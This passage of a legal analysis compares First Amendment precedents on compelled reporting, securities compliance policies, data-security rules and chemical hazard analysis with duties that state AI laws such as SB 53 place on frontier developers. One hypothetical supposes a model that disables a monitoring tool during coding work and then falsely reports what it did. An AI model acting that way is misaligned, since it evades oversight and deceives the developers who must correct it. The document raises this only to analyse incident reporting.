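- Sindel had to give the government information his clients had given him voluntarily. He did not have to tell the public anything he disagreed with.

The first reason is weaker now because *FAIR* and *NIFLA* both treated compelled statements of fact as subject to the First Amendment. A court today could not dismiss a compelled-speech claim merely because the required statement is not ideological.

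The second reason is sounder but has no obvious limit, since a government can describe most of what it does as essential. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, relied on it in *United States v. Arnold* (2014) to uphold a duty to register as a sex offender. The third reason looks strongest, because a private report to an agency does not make the filer speak publicly, and neither the payer nor the public is likely to mistake it for the filer's own view.

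*Sindel*, the leading decision on reports as speech, concerns names and amounts and does not settle whether the government may compel an opinion. A newer version of the form included a box to mark if the payment was a "suspicious transaction". The Eighth Circuit saw a serious problem with making a lawyer give such an opinion about a client, but its concern was the client's Sixth Amendment right to counsel. It did not have to decide the issue because Sindel had used that version only for Jane Doe.

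Courts have also considered First Amendment challenges to the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021 to make companies report their real owners to FinCEN. Opponents challenged the act on many constitutional grounds. In 2024, federal judges in Oregon (*Firestone v. Yellen*) and Virginia (*Community Associations Institute v. Yellen*) refused to block it and found the challengers unlikely to succeed, including on their First Amendment claims. Those rulings were preliminary, and they concerned purely factual information such as names and addresses. The judges who ruled against the act relied on other grounds. An Alabama judge held in 2024 that Congress lacked the power to pass it, and a Michigan judge held in 2025 that it authorized unreasonable searches.

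FinCEN has since removed most of the duty at issue in these cases. Its final rule of August 2026 permanently exempts U.S. companies from reporting their owners, according to Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026), and FinCEN will delete the ownership information that U.S. persons have already submitted. Because only some foreign companies must still report, an appeals court is less likely to issue a full ruling on whether requiring ownership reports compels speech.

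### The ban on telling the customer

The Bank Secrecy Act restricts speech most directly by barring a bank and its employees from telling a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report about him. In *Shultz*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that banks were "left free to adopt whatever customer notification procedures they desire". Congress removed that freedom for suspicious activity reports in 1992, so *Shultz* offers no support for the ban. A bank can still tell a customer about an ordinary currency report.

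The ban is narrower than banks have sometimes assumed. FinCEN and the banking agencies issued a joint statement on it in September 2026, which Morrison Foerster summarizes. A bank may not disclose the report or anything that would reveal its existence, but it may discuss the underlying facts. It may ask the painter where the cash came from, and may tell him that it is delaying a transaction because of suspected fraud.

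A free-speech challenge to this ban would be more serious than a challenge to the duty to report, because the ban forbids true statements based on their content. The government's best defense is that a suspect who learns of a report can move the money or flee, and that the ban covers little beyond disclosures that could tip off a suspect. California's SB 53 has no such ban, so a developer may announce an incident it has reported. A state that wanted to forbid such announcements could not rely on *Sindel*, which upheld only a duty to report.

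### Incident reports that go only to a state

An AI incident report shares the feature that mattered most in *Sindel*, because the developer must tell the state but need not tell the public. SB 53 also requires only the date, a short and plain statement of what happened, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Like the banks in *Shultz*, the developer is a party to the event it reports. It could not refuse to report on the ground that the report might incriminate it, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination.

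The comparison works best when a fact triggers the duty to report. If someone steals a model's weights and a death results, a developer reporting it is in much the same position as a bank reporting $12,000 in cash. The comparison is weaker when the incident is a model's deception of its developer. Suppose a model disables a monitoring tool while working on the company's own code, then gives a false account of what it did. The developer must decide whether this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and its own researchers may disagree. That resembles the "suspicious transaction" box, which *Sindel* did not rule on. Banks make similar judgments in suspicious activity reports, which helps the state's case, but neither *Shultz* nor *Sindel* upheld a duty to make them.

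A developer could also dispute that these reports serve an essential operation of government, because tracking AI incidents is a new function, unlike collecting taxes or hearing evidence. The state would answer that responding to deaths and disasters is as old as either, and that an emergency agency can't respond to something it doesn't know about. The state's argument seems better, at least for incidents that have already hurt someone. Even so, *Sindel* binds federal trial courts only in seven states, which do not include California, New York or Illinois. Judges elsewhere may still find it persuasive.

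The summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which California and Illinois also collect in confidence, are harder to defend under *Sindel*. Sindel only had to pass on names he already knew, while a developer must give the state its own assessment of what its models might do, which may be almost entirely opinion. The state can still argue that only a few officials will read the report, but to justify requiring its content, the state would need support from cases about hazard analysis.

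## Written policies a firm must follow: securities regulation

A frontier AI framework is a set of rules that a company writes for itself and must then obey. Investment firms have had a similar duty since 2004, when the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring registered investment advisers and funds to adopt written policies. The SEC can penalize a firm for having inadequate policies, or for not following adequate ones, even if no client lost money. Firms have challenged some SEC rules on free-speech grounds, but courts have reviewed securities law as a whole on those grounds much less than one would expect, given that it mostly regulates words.

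### The rules for advisers and funds

Rule 206(4)-7, reproduced in FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices*, prohibits a registered adviser from giving investment advice unless it has adopted and implemented written policies "reasonably designed to prevent violation" of the Investment Advisers Act. The adviser must review at least once a year whether the policies are adequate and effective, and must put a chief compliance officer in charge of them. The act separately prohibits conduct such as defrauding clients, so the policies help the adviser meet duties it would have even without them.

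The SEC adopted this rule in 2003, together with Rule 38a-1 for funds, after discovering that some fund managers had let favored investors trade fund shares after hours at that day's price. The SEC's *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers* explains that advisers differ too much for one list of required policies to suit them all. Coglianese and Lazer give this as one reason for regulating firms through their own plans. Each adviser must identify its own conflicts of interest and other risks, then write policies to address them. The SEC expects the policies to cover ten topics where they are relevant, including how the firm divides trades among clients, values their holdings and protects their records. A small adviser with no conflicts can write a much simpler manual than a large firm. Firms must keep every policy in force during the past five years, so an examiner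 can compare what a firm did with its policy at the time.

Rule 38a-1 also protects a fund's compliance officer from the fund's managers. The board, including a majority of its independent directors, must approve the policies and the officer's pay, and only the board can remove her. She must report to the board in writing every year and meet the independent directors without management present. Nobody at the fund or its adviser may coerce or mislead her. The SEC added these protections because it had seen executives overrule compliance staff who objected to harmful trading by investors who did other business with the firm. It also considered requiring outside compliance reviews, as Illinois now does for AI developers, but chose not to at the time and left the option open.

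The adviser rule has a substantive side because the SEC can judge whether a firm's policies are good enough. In 2003 the SEC announced that inadequate policies would by themselves violate the rule, which lets it act before clients are harmed. An early commentary published by the Federalist Society called the rule "procedural rather than substantive", but also possibly the most significant rule the SEC had adopted for advisers.

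The SEC's 2023 rules on private funds would have required every registered adviser to document its annual compliance review in writing. The Fifth Circuit vacated the rules in June 2024, and the SEC's *Private Fund Advisers; Documentation of Registered Investment Adviser Compliance Reviews* (2024) removed the new text from the rulebook. The court held that the SEC had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and the court did not rely on the First Amendment.

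### Penalties without a victim

Marathon Asset Management, a New York adviser with more than $25 billion under management, buys the debt of companies in financial trouble. Large creditors of such a company often form a committee to negotiate with it, and Marathon joins several of these committees a year. A committee member could learn confidential information that would move the price of the company's bonds, and then trade on it.

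The SEC's *In the Matter of Marathon Asset Management, L.P.* (2024) describes a committee of creditors of a foreign company hurt by the pandemic, which Marathon's analysts joined in 2020. The committee's financial adviser signed a confidentiality agreement with the company in October and began to receive private information. Marathon's analysts were on calls with the adviser and also discussed strategy with the firm's trader. Marathon did not sign a confidentiality agreement or stop trading until November 5. Between September and that date, it added bonds with a face value of €94 million to its position.

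Marathon had written procedures against insider trading, one of which listed service on a creditors' committee as a situation that called for care. But it had no procedure for checking how a committee's financial adviser handled confidential information. The SEC found that the policies were not reasonably designed for a firm that regularly did this kind of business. It censured Marathon and imposed a $1.5 million penalty, more than California could collect for one violation of SB 53. Marathon neither admitted nor denied the findings.

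The SEC did not accuse Marathon of misusing any information, as Bloomberg's *Marathon Asset to Pay $1.5 Million Over Internal Policy Lapse* (2024) noted. The order states in a footnote that the SEC can penalize a firm over its policies without finding an underlying violation. The SEC also does not have to prove that the firm meant to break the law.

Because Marathon settled, no judge reviewed that position. The SEC came closer to a court test in December 2024, when it sued Silver Point Capital, another adviser that trades distressed debt. It alleged that the firm failed to monitor a lawyer who sat on a creditors' committee in Puerto Rico's bankruptcy and also spoke with the firm's traders. According to the complaint, the lawyer, who had since died, had "hundreds of opportunities" to pass on confidential information, though it was "impossible to know" whether he ever did. In March 2025 SEC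 staff told the court they planned to drop the case. Dean and Burton (2025), in *Why A Rare SEC Dismissal May Not Reflect A New Approach*, doubted that the SEC had abandoned such cases, but thought those based only on deficient policies may be harder to win in court. Dean used to help run the SEC unit that brings such cases.

The SEC has continued to enforce firms' own policies since then. In June 2026 an adviser agreed to pay $100 million after its former co-chief investment officer allegedly gave profitable trades to favored accounts. According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Fines Adviser $100 Million for Failing to Detect Alleged Cherry Picking* (2026), the SEC faulted the firm mainly for failing to police the trading and enforce its written policies. Baker McKenzie's *Non-compliance with client agreements risks SEC attention* (2026) reports that the following month the SEC settled a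 case against Papamarkou Wellner, a New York adviser, partly over its failure to implement some of its policies. The SEC also found that the firm had broken its fee agreements with clients.

### Why securities law mostly avoids free-speech review

Securities law regulates speech at nearly every step. A company generally may not offer shares to the public until it files a registration statement covering topics the SEC prescribes. SEC staff can ask for changes before the company sells anything. A shareholder who solicits other shareholders' votes must generally file the solicitation with the SEC. Courts would quickly strike down a state law that put the same conditions on political pamphlets.

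In *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (2004), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer tried to explain why lawyers rarely raise the First Amendment in some fields where the law regulates speech by its content. He listed securities regulation, antitrust and much of contract law among these fields. Philosophers have defended free speech as a means to truth, a condition of self-government and a part of personal autonomy, but Schauer argued that none of these theories predicts which fields the First Amendment covers. He argued that the boundary depends more on politics, economics and legal culture, including whether a group with resources finds a free-speech argument useful and whether lawyers take that argument seriously.

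The history of securities law fits this account. Congress created modern securities regulation in 1933 and 1934, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not protect ordinary commercial advertising as speech until the 1970s. By then, firms and their lawyers had been filing SEC documents for four decades. AI laws, by contrast, were passed when free-speech challenges to business regulation were already common, and the companies they cover can afford good lawyers. Schauer's account therefore explains why securities law escaped free-speech review, but it doesn't give states a reason to exempt AI law too.

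The U.S. Supreme Court has endorsed the exemption only in passing. In *Ohralik*, the case about a lawyer who solicited accident victims, it listed corporate proxy statements and the exchange of information about securities among the communications that the government regulates without violating the First Amendment. The remark was dictum, meaning it was not needed to decide the case. The securities cases the Court cited concerned insider trading and misleading statements, so they offer little guidance on a duty to write something. Justice Powell, who wrote *Ohralik*, repeated the list in a footnote to his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a case about a false credit report. Only two other justices joined that opinion.

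In the same month, the Court avoided the question in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran an investment advisory firm that lost its SEC registration after he was convicted of offenses that included misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC asked a court to stop him. The majority held that the Investment Advisers Act did not apply to him as a publisher because it exempts genuine financial publications of general and regular circulation, so the Court did not have to decide the First Amendment issue.

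Justice White, joined by two colleagues, would have ruled for Lowe on constitutional grounds. He thought the government could license people who advise a client about that client's own affairs, and that any effect on their speech was incidental. Lowe's newsletters gave every subscriber the same advice, so White considered a ban on them a direct restriction on speech. Lower courts later built on his opinion to create a category of "professional speech" with weaker protection, which the Supreme Court declined to recognize in *NIFLA*.

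### Where firms have tested the exemption

In an early case, *SEC v. Wall Street Publishing Institute* (1988), the SEC accused a magazine of running flattering articles about companies in return for benefits such as advertising and reprint purchases. Federal law requires anyone who promotes a security for payment from the issuer to disclose the payment. The magazine claimed freedom of the press, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the SEC could compel the disclosure. The court treated speech about buying and selling securities as a separate category, over which the government has at least as much power as it has over commercial speech, and did not decide whether the articles were commercial speech.

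The same court, the D.C. Circuit, distinguished between disclosure to the agency and disclosure to the public in *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011). Full Value was a hedge fund that bought stakes in companies and pressed them to make changes that would raise the share price. Investment managers with at least $100 million in securities must report their holdings to the SEC every quarter, and the SEC publishes the reports unless it grants an exemption or confidential treatment. Full Value feared that publishing its holdings would push up a target's share price before it had bought enough shares. It asked the SEC to keep its holdings secret but would not tell the SEC what they were, and the SEC refused.

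The court held that the SEC could require the information for itself, since the SEC would be the only audience and the court saw no attempt to manipulate public debate. It cited *Sindel*, the decision on cash reports to the tax authorities, and compared the filing to other disclosures that government needs for its essential operations. The requirement only had to be a rational way of deciding who deserved secrecy. The court did not decide whether the SEC could publish the holdings, because the fund could still win secrecy by filing a proper application. It also rejected the fund's argument that the SEC was taking its property, reasoning that a trade secret keeps its value when its owner shares it with someone obliged to protect it. *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court* (Stride, 2011) reported that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in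 place without endorsing it.

*Full Value* goes further than *Sindel* because a manager who wants confidential treatment must describe its investment strategy and explain why disclosure would be harmful, which takes more judgment than supplying a name and an amount. The case therefore helps a state defend a requirement that AI developers send it confidential summaries of risk. The comparison is imperfect because a manager has to give these explanations only if it asks for secrecy, while California and Illinois require the summaries from every large developer.

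In the conflict-minerals case, the D.C. Circuit refused to apply lenient First Amendment review to a disclosure just because the SEC required it. Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had financed themselves by trading in minerals such as gold and tin, so in 2010 Congress directed the SEC to make companies that use these minerals investigate where they came from. A company that could not rule out a link to the armed groups had to say, in a report to the SEC and on its website, that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers sued, objecting on First Amendment grounds only to that description and not to the investigation or the rest of the report.

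In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit struck down a requirement that companies describe certain products as not found to be "DRC conflict free". It upheld that ruling on rehearing in 2015, by two votes to one. The majority thought the description made a company accept moral responsibility for a war, so it was not an uncontroversial fact. It also limited *Zauderer*, the lenient test for factual disclosures, to advertising and product labels. The requirement failed the stricter test for commercial speech because the government had not shown that the description would reduce violence in the Congo. Companies still have to investigate their suppliers and file reports.

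The Fifth Circuit was more receptive in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023). The SEC had ordered companies that buy back their own shares to report the daily purchases and explain their reasons. Business groups argued that these reasons are opinions, but the court said they are facts about the company that investors have a legitimate interest in knowing. It applied *Zauderer*, although the rule did not concern deceptive advertising, and rejected the speech claim. Sokhansanj and Arnold count the case among those that read *Zauderer* broadly. The SEC still lost because it had not properly answered public comments or analyzed the rule's costs and benefits, and the court vacated the rule that December.

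The buyback ruling gives California a useful argument about its duty to publish a framework. A published framework mostly describes what a developer does, such as which tests it runs before a release and who can stop the release. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, those are facts about the company, even when they reflect its judgment. A forecast that a new model could help someone build a weapon is harder to describe as a fact about the company, and the court had no reason to consider forecasts. The Fifth Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in any of the three states with AI laws.

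### Whether the exemption is justified

Nicholas Wolfson, a law professor, argued in *Corporate First Amendment Rights and the SEC* (1990) that the exemption has no principled basis. He saw no clear line between speech about companies and speech about politics. For example, a shareholder's letter urging other shareholders to vote against a merger because it would close a town's only factory is about both corporate control and public policy. The SEC can regulate that letter in ways that a court would never allow for a letter to a newspaper. Wolfson would have given such speech full First Amendment protection.

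Sean Griffith made a narrower criticism in *What's "Controversial" About ESG?* (2023), which concerns environmental, social and governance disclosures. He would keep lenient review for disclosures that protect investors' financial interests but wants closer review when the government uses securities law to advance one side of a contested social question. His main example was the SEC's proposal to make companies report on climate change. The conflict-minerals ruling supports him, since the law aimed to reduce violence abroad rather than protect investors' money. Businesses have made similar objections to California's climate-disclosure laws.

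In *What Twenty-First-Century Free Speech Law Means for Securities Regulation* (2023), Helen Norton answers critics of the exemption by arguing that free speech should serve listeners as well as speakers, especially when speakers know much more than listeners. A company selling shares knows its own finances and a buyer generally can't check them, so compelled disclosure gives the buyer more information to act on. This is a better defense than history alone, and it answers Wolfson's point that no line separates business from politics, because it depends instead on what the listener can find out. It is a weaker answer to Griffith. A factory's exposure to rising seas matters to its investors financially and is also politically contested, so a rule about it can fit both his categories.

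Norton's argument could extend to AI, since a developer knows far more about its unreleased models than anyone outside the company. But investors use disclosures to decide whether to buy, while most people who would be hurt in a catastrophe have no such decision to make about the developer. They could use a published framework mainly to put pressure on the company or on legislators. A court might regard that as public debate, where compelled speech faces the most resistance.

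### Applying the precedent to a frontier AI framework

The duty to write and follow policies transfers best to frontier AI. An investment adviser's compliance manual, like an AI developer's safety framework, contains the firm's own rules, and the government can penalize a departure before anyone is hurt. Neither duty depends on the content of a public message. An agency has enforced such a duty for two decades, which shows that it is workable. This record does not establish that the duty is constitutional, because none of these cases produced a First Amendment ruling. Whether long acceptance counts as legal authority is a separate dispute.

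The adviser rule is also easier to describe as a regulation of conduct. An adviser's policies must be reasonably designed to prevent violations of a statute that already prohibits fraud and other abuses. The AI laws have no similar underlying ban and ask developers only to describe an approach. California could not bring a case like the one against Marathon by arguing that a framework suits the company's business poorly, unless the framework was too thin to comply at all. To strengthen the conduct argument, a state could borrow the SEC's wording and require a framework reasonably designed to prevent a defined harm. Developers would then have a different objection, that the requirement gives officials more control over what the framework says.

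Enforcing a published promise raises fewer difficulties. The SEC said in its 2003 release that a fund that discloses limits on rapid trading and then ignores them violates the laws against fraud. SB 53 similarly prohibits a large developer from misleading people about whether it follows its framework. A court can uphold that prohibition without a special rule for securities, because the First Amendment does not protect a business that misleads people about what it does.

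A duty to publish depends much more on the history of securities law and on investor protection. If a frontier developer sells shares to the public, SEC rules require its prospectus to describe the material risks of investing, which could include a catastrophe caused by its models. A court would probably review that requirement leniently, but it could apply strict scrutiny if SB 53 requires the same company to post a similar paragraph on its website for the general public.

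## Information-security programs: health records and financial data

A frontier AI framework must cover how the developer protects the weights of its unreleased models from theft and tampering. Federal law has required similar protection for the customer data of many financial firms since 2003 and for electronic medical records since 2005. Firms subject to these rules must write down their risks and decisions, but the purpose is to control who can read or change certain files. Some firms have fought regulators in court over data security, on grounds that had little to do with speech.

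### The HIPAA Security Rule

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It covers most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, and the contractors that handle electronic records for them. The current text is in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, under the title *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*.

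A hospital must start with a risk analysis, an "accurate and thorough" assessment of what could compromise its electronic records. It has to consider confidentiality (only authorized people can read a record), integrity (nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it) and availability (a doctor can open it when she needs it). The next step is risk management, which means adopting security measures that reduce those risks to a reasonable and appropriate level. The measures fall into three groups:

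- Administrative safeguards govern people and procedures. The hospital names a security official, trains staff, punishes employees who break the rules, reviews activity logs and plans for emergencies. HHS's *Security Standards* describes these as the foundation of a security program.
- Physical safeguards protect buildings and equipment, for example by limiting who can enter a server room and by wiping a disk before someone reuses it.
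- Technical safeguards are built into the computer systems, such as a separate login for each user and a log of who opened which record.

Many of the specific measures, such as backing up data, are "required", and a hospital must carry them out. Others, such as encrypting data, are "addressable". For each addressable measure, the hospital must assess whether it is reasonable and appropriate in its own circumstances, weighing its size and capabilities, its existing technology, the cost, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risk. If the measure is reasonable and appropriate, the hospital must adopt it. If not, the hospital must document why, and adopt an equivalent alternative if one would be reasonable.

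The hospital must keep its written policies, and any other records the rule requires, for six years after it created them or they were last in effect, whichever is later. It must show them to the employees who carry out the procedures, but it does not have to publish them.

### One laptop, from risk analysis to documented decision

Suppose a clinic lets 20 doctors take laptops home, and each laptop holds the records of about 1,000 patients. The clinic's risk analysis identifies theft as a threat. Thieves have taken two of the laptops in the past five years, so the clinic can expect to lose another within two or three years, exposing the records of about 1,000 patients.

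The clinic then considers encryption, which scrambles the files so that a thief without the key cannot read them. The laptops already have encryption software, turning it on costs little, and the risk is likely and serious. Encryption is therefore reasonable and appropriate, so the clinic must adopt it.

Another laptop runs an old ultrasound machine whose software fails on an encrypted disk. The clinic may write a memo explaining why encrypting this laptop would not be reasonable, and choose an alternative, such as locking the laptop to the machine, moving the scans to an encrypted server every evening and deleting the local copies. If the clinic signs the memo in March 2026 and replaces the machine in March 2029, it must keep the memo until March 2035.

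The memo contains judgments about likelihood and cost as well as facts, but the clinic writes it to decide how to handle a laptop. If HHS later found the alternative inadequate, it would fault the clinic for leaving patients' records exposed.

HHS proposed in January 2025 to remove much of this discretion by ending the distinction between required and addressable measures and making encryption mandatory, with limited exceptions. Epstein Becker Green's *HIPAA Security Rule Redline* (2025), which marks the changes against the existing text, shows that HHS also proposed defining "vulnerability" and naming servers, smartphones and tablets in its definition of a workstation. The proposal had not taken effect by June 4, 2026, when the eCFR still listed encryption as addressable.

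### The FTC's Safeguards Rule

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required financial regulators to set security standards for customer data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, wrote the standards for firms that other financial regulators do not supervise, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. The eCFR's *Elements* lists these firms' main duties.

Each firm must put a "Qualified Individual" in charge of its security program. This person can work for an outside contractor, but the firm remains responsible. The firm must also write a risk assessment that sets criteria for ranking threats and judging its existing controls, and describes how it will mitigate or accept each risk. Accepting a risk does not exempt the firm from the rule's specific requirements.

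Several of those requirements are stricter than HIPAA's. Firms must encrypt customer data unless they determine that this is infeasible, in which case the Qualified Individual must review and approve an effective alternative. A mortgage broker with 20 laptops, like the clinic, would start from a duty to encrypt and could not treat cost as one factor among several. Firms must also monitor their systems continuously, or have someone try to break into them every year and scan them for known weaknesses every six months. The Qualified Individual must report in writing to the board at least once a year on matters such as test results, security failures and recommended changes.

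Small firms have fewer duties. According to the National Law Review, a firm with data on fewer than 5,000 customers does not have to write a risk assessment or an incident response plan.

The FTC added a duty to report breaches in its *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023). If someone steals a laptop with unencrypted data on at least 500 consumers, the firm must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering the theft. The notice gives the type of data, the number of people affected, the dates if known and a general description of the event. The FTC planned to put these notices in a public database, but they contain only facts about the event. The firm does not have to predict anything or defend its security.

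### What firms argued in court

M.D. Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, had an unencrypted laptop stolen in 2012. It held data on 29,021 people, according to the privacy-training company TeachPrivacy. Employees also lost two unencrypted USB drives in 2012 and 2013. HHS fined the hospital $4,348,000. The hospital already had a written encryption policy when the laptop was stolen, and by January 2013 it had encrypted 98% of its 33,385 computers, according to Mondaq (2021).

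The hospital took the fine to the Fifth Circuit, which threw it out in 2021. Justia's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021) lists four grounds:

- The encryption rule required the hospital to implement "a mechanism", and it had one. As Mintz's *Fifth Circuit Vacates $4.3M HIPAA Penalty* (2021) explains, the court did not read the rule as a guarantee that the mechanism would cover every device.
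- The rule against disclosing records covers deliberate acts. The court thought it "defies reason" to say that a hospital discloses information when someone steals it, in a passage quoted in *What does the Fifth Circuit's vacating of HHS HIPAA fines mean* (2021).
- HHS could not penalize some hospitals and excuse others for similar losses without a good reason.
- The amount was unlawful. HHS itself conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000.

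Francis (2021) argued that the first ruling undermines the flexibility on which the Security Rule depends. That criticism is persuasive, because if any encryption system is enough, a hospital has little reason to ask whether its own is adequate for its risks. The wording of a duty matters in AI laws too. SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its framework as well as implement it, so a developer that departed from its own security rules could not easily defend itself by showing that it had rules.

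Two other well-known cases arose under the FTC's general power to stop unfair practices, not under the Safeguards Rule. The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) concerned a hotel company that hackers breached three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the hackers took payment card data from more than 619,000 consumers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. It also alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text and that one hotel's system used "micros" as both username and password.

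Wyndham argued that the FTC had no power over cybersecurity, because Congress had later passed narrower data-security laws that would have been unnecessary if the FTC already had that power. The court disagreed, since Congress could have had other reasons to pass them. Wyndham also argued that it had no fair notice of which security measures the law required. Paul Hastings' *Caveat Vendor* quotes the court's answer that Wyndham was entitled to notice of what the statute requires, not of how the FTC interprets it. The statute weighs likely harm to consumers against the benefits of a practice. A company that had suffered repeated breaches could see that it might fail this test, and the FTC had already published security advice and brought similar cases. The court was only deciding whether the lawsuit could proceed, so it took the FTC's allegations as true.

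LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer, did better. Against company policy, its billing manager's computer had LimeWire, a music-sharing program, and the manager accidentally shared a 1,718-page file with personal information on 9,300 people through it. A security company, Tiversa, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The FTC eventually ordered LabMD to establish a "reasonably designed" security program and have outside experts assess it every two years for 20 years.

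LabMD argued that the FTC lacked authority over its data practices, that the unfairness standard was too vague and that it had received no fair notice. The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018) assumed without deciding that poor security could be an unfair practice, then set aside the FTC's order because it did not prohibit anything specific. The court imagined a hearing on whether LabMD had violated the order by omitting some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need *x*, and the FTC's expert testifies that it does. Since the order does not mention *x*, the judge has no basis for choosing between them. If she orders *x* anyway, the FTC can return later and demand *y*, until the court is running the company's security.

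The court suggested that the FTC could have enforced a narrow order, such as one requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs. Regulations can also supply the detail that the order lacked. The Safeguards Rule, for example, now specifies encryption and multi-factor authentication (a login that requires more than a password).

None of these three decisions resolves a First Amendment claim. The Third Circuit had agreed to hear only FTC power and fair notice, and the other two courts ruled on the fine and on the wording of the order. The best-known speech claims in this field concern related issues. LabMD and its chief executive, Michael Daugherty, sued FTC lawyers, alleging that they had retaliated against him for criticizing the agency. The D.C. Circuit held in 2018 that the lawyers were immune. Daugherty did not claim in that suit that a duty to write a security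 plan compels speech.

The credit bureau Trans Union came closer when it challenged FTC privacy rules under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Those rules limit how firms share customers' financial information with outsiders, and Trans Union argued that they restricted its speech. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in *Trans Union LLC v. FTC* (2002). The ruling helps regulators somewhat, because a rule against sharing information is easier to describe as a burden on speech than a duty to protect the same information from thieves. However, the U.S. Supreme Court has since given data more protection as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

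### Applying the precedent to model weights

Of the topics in a frontier AI framework, weight security has the closest match in an established program. Model weights are files, and they are protected in much the same way as medical or financial records. The Safeguards Rule requires a firm to give employees access only to the data they need for their jobs, and to detect tampering by authorized users. An AI developer could apply both measures to an engineer who tries to copy or secretly retrain an unreleased model. HIPAA's access controls apply to software programs as well as people, which would be useful at a company whose AI agents work on its code.

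A duty to secure these files does not require the developer to take a position on any public question, unlike impact assessments about children online, which courts have treated as compelled speech. If a state required developers to use reasonable security and keep records of it, a court would probably see the records as incidental to the conduct, as in *FAIR*. A developer also has its own reasons to keep competitors from stealing its weights, so it would struggle to argue that the duty forces it to express something it doesn't believe.

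This argument applies less well to the current AI laws than it would to such a statute. California and Illinois require a large developer to publish its approach to weight security in its framework, whereas HIPAA and the Safeguards Rule do not require firms to publish their security policies. A developer can redact details that would endanger its cybersecurity, which reduces the burden but also gives the public less information. A state could avoid this problem by collecting the full plan in confidence.

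The AI laws also lack a minimum standard of security, whereas a clinic must reduce its risks to a reasonable level. A state defending the AI duty therefore has less conduct to point to. It could add a requirement of reasonable security, but developers would probably respond with Wyndham's argument that it lacked fair notice. *Wyndham* suggests that such a standard can survive, at least in a civil case, while *LabMD* suggests that a court order enforcing it should name particular measures. An order to "maintain reasonable security for model weights" might be too vague to enforce, whereas an order requiring two employees to approve every copy of the weights would avoid that problem.

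Security rules for AI models would also address a different kind of harm. Medical and financial rules protect people whose data a firm holds, but a developer's weights are its own property, and the state's interest is in preventing a thief from using the model to hurt others. Experts disagree about how likely that is. That disagreement matters little if the law only requires the developer to guard the files, but it matters more if the developer must also explain how dangerous the stolen model would be, because the developer would then have to make a contested forecast about its own technology.

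The analogy would fail if a state prohibited a developer from releasing its own weights. The AI laws require security only for unreleased models, so a company remains free to publish a model. A ban on publication would restrict what the developer chooses to share, and developers could cite *Sorrell* against it. To defend a ban, a state would have to address the unsettled question of whether model weights count as speech, which it can largely avoid when defending a duty to prevent theft.

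## Hazard analysis at chemical plants, and who may read it

California and Illinois require AI developers to assess disasters that have not happened. Chemical companies have had to do the same since the 1990s. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires them to analyze accidents that could hurt workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires them to estimate how far a chemical release could travel beyond the plant. The OSHA analyses have mostly stayed inside the plants. Congress originally meant the public to read the EPA estimates, then restricted access to the most alarming part.

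### Two rules after two disasters

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the business. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips Petroleum plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. OSHA proposed a rule on process safety in 1990, and in November of that year Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require one. Congress also told EPA to write rules protecting the surrounding community and to coordinate with OSHA. OSHA published its standard in 1992, and EPA published its rule in 1996. Under the regulation in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, EPA accepts a hazard analysis that a plant has updated for OSHA.

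### How a plant analyzes its own hazards

OSHA's standard (29 C.F.R. 1910.119) covers any process that holds at least a set quantity of a listed chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. Employers must run a 14-part program that mostly governs daily work. They must write operating procedures, train workers and contractors, maintain equipment, issue permits for welding near the process, plan for emergencies and review most changes to the process before making them.

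The central part is the process hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong. OSHA requires the employer to compile written information about the chemicals, technology and equipment before the analysis begins. The team that does the analysis must include people with expertise in engineering and operations, an employee who knows that particular process, and someone who knows the method. The standard names several acceptable methods, from checklists to fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures), and allows equivalent ones.

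Suppose a paper mill disinfects its water with chlorine, which arrives in steel containers holding 2,000 pounds each. The team might use a hazard and operability study, in which it divides the system into sections and asks what would happen in each if the flow, pressure or temperature departed from the design. For example, if the flow reversed in the pipe from the container to the water, water could enter the container. Wet chlorine corrodes steel, so the container could eventually leak. The team records the cause, the consequence and the existing safeguards, such as a one-way valve, and decides whether to recommend another.

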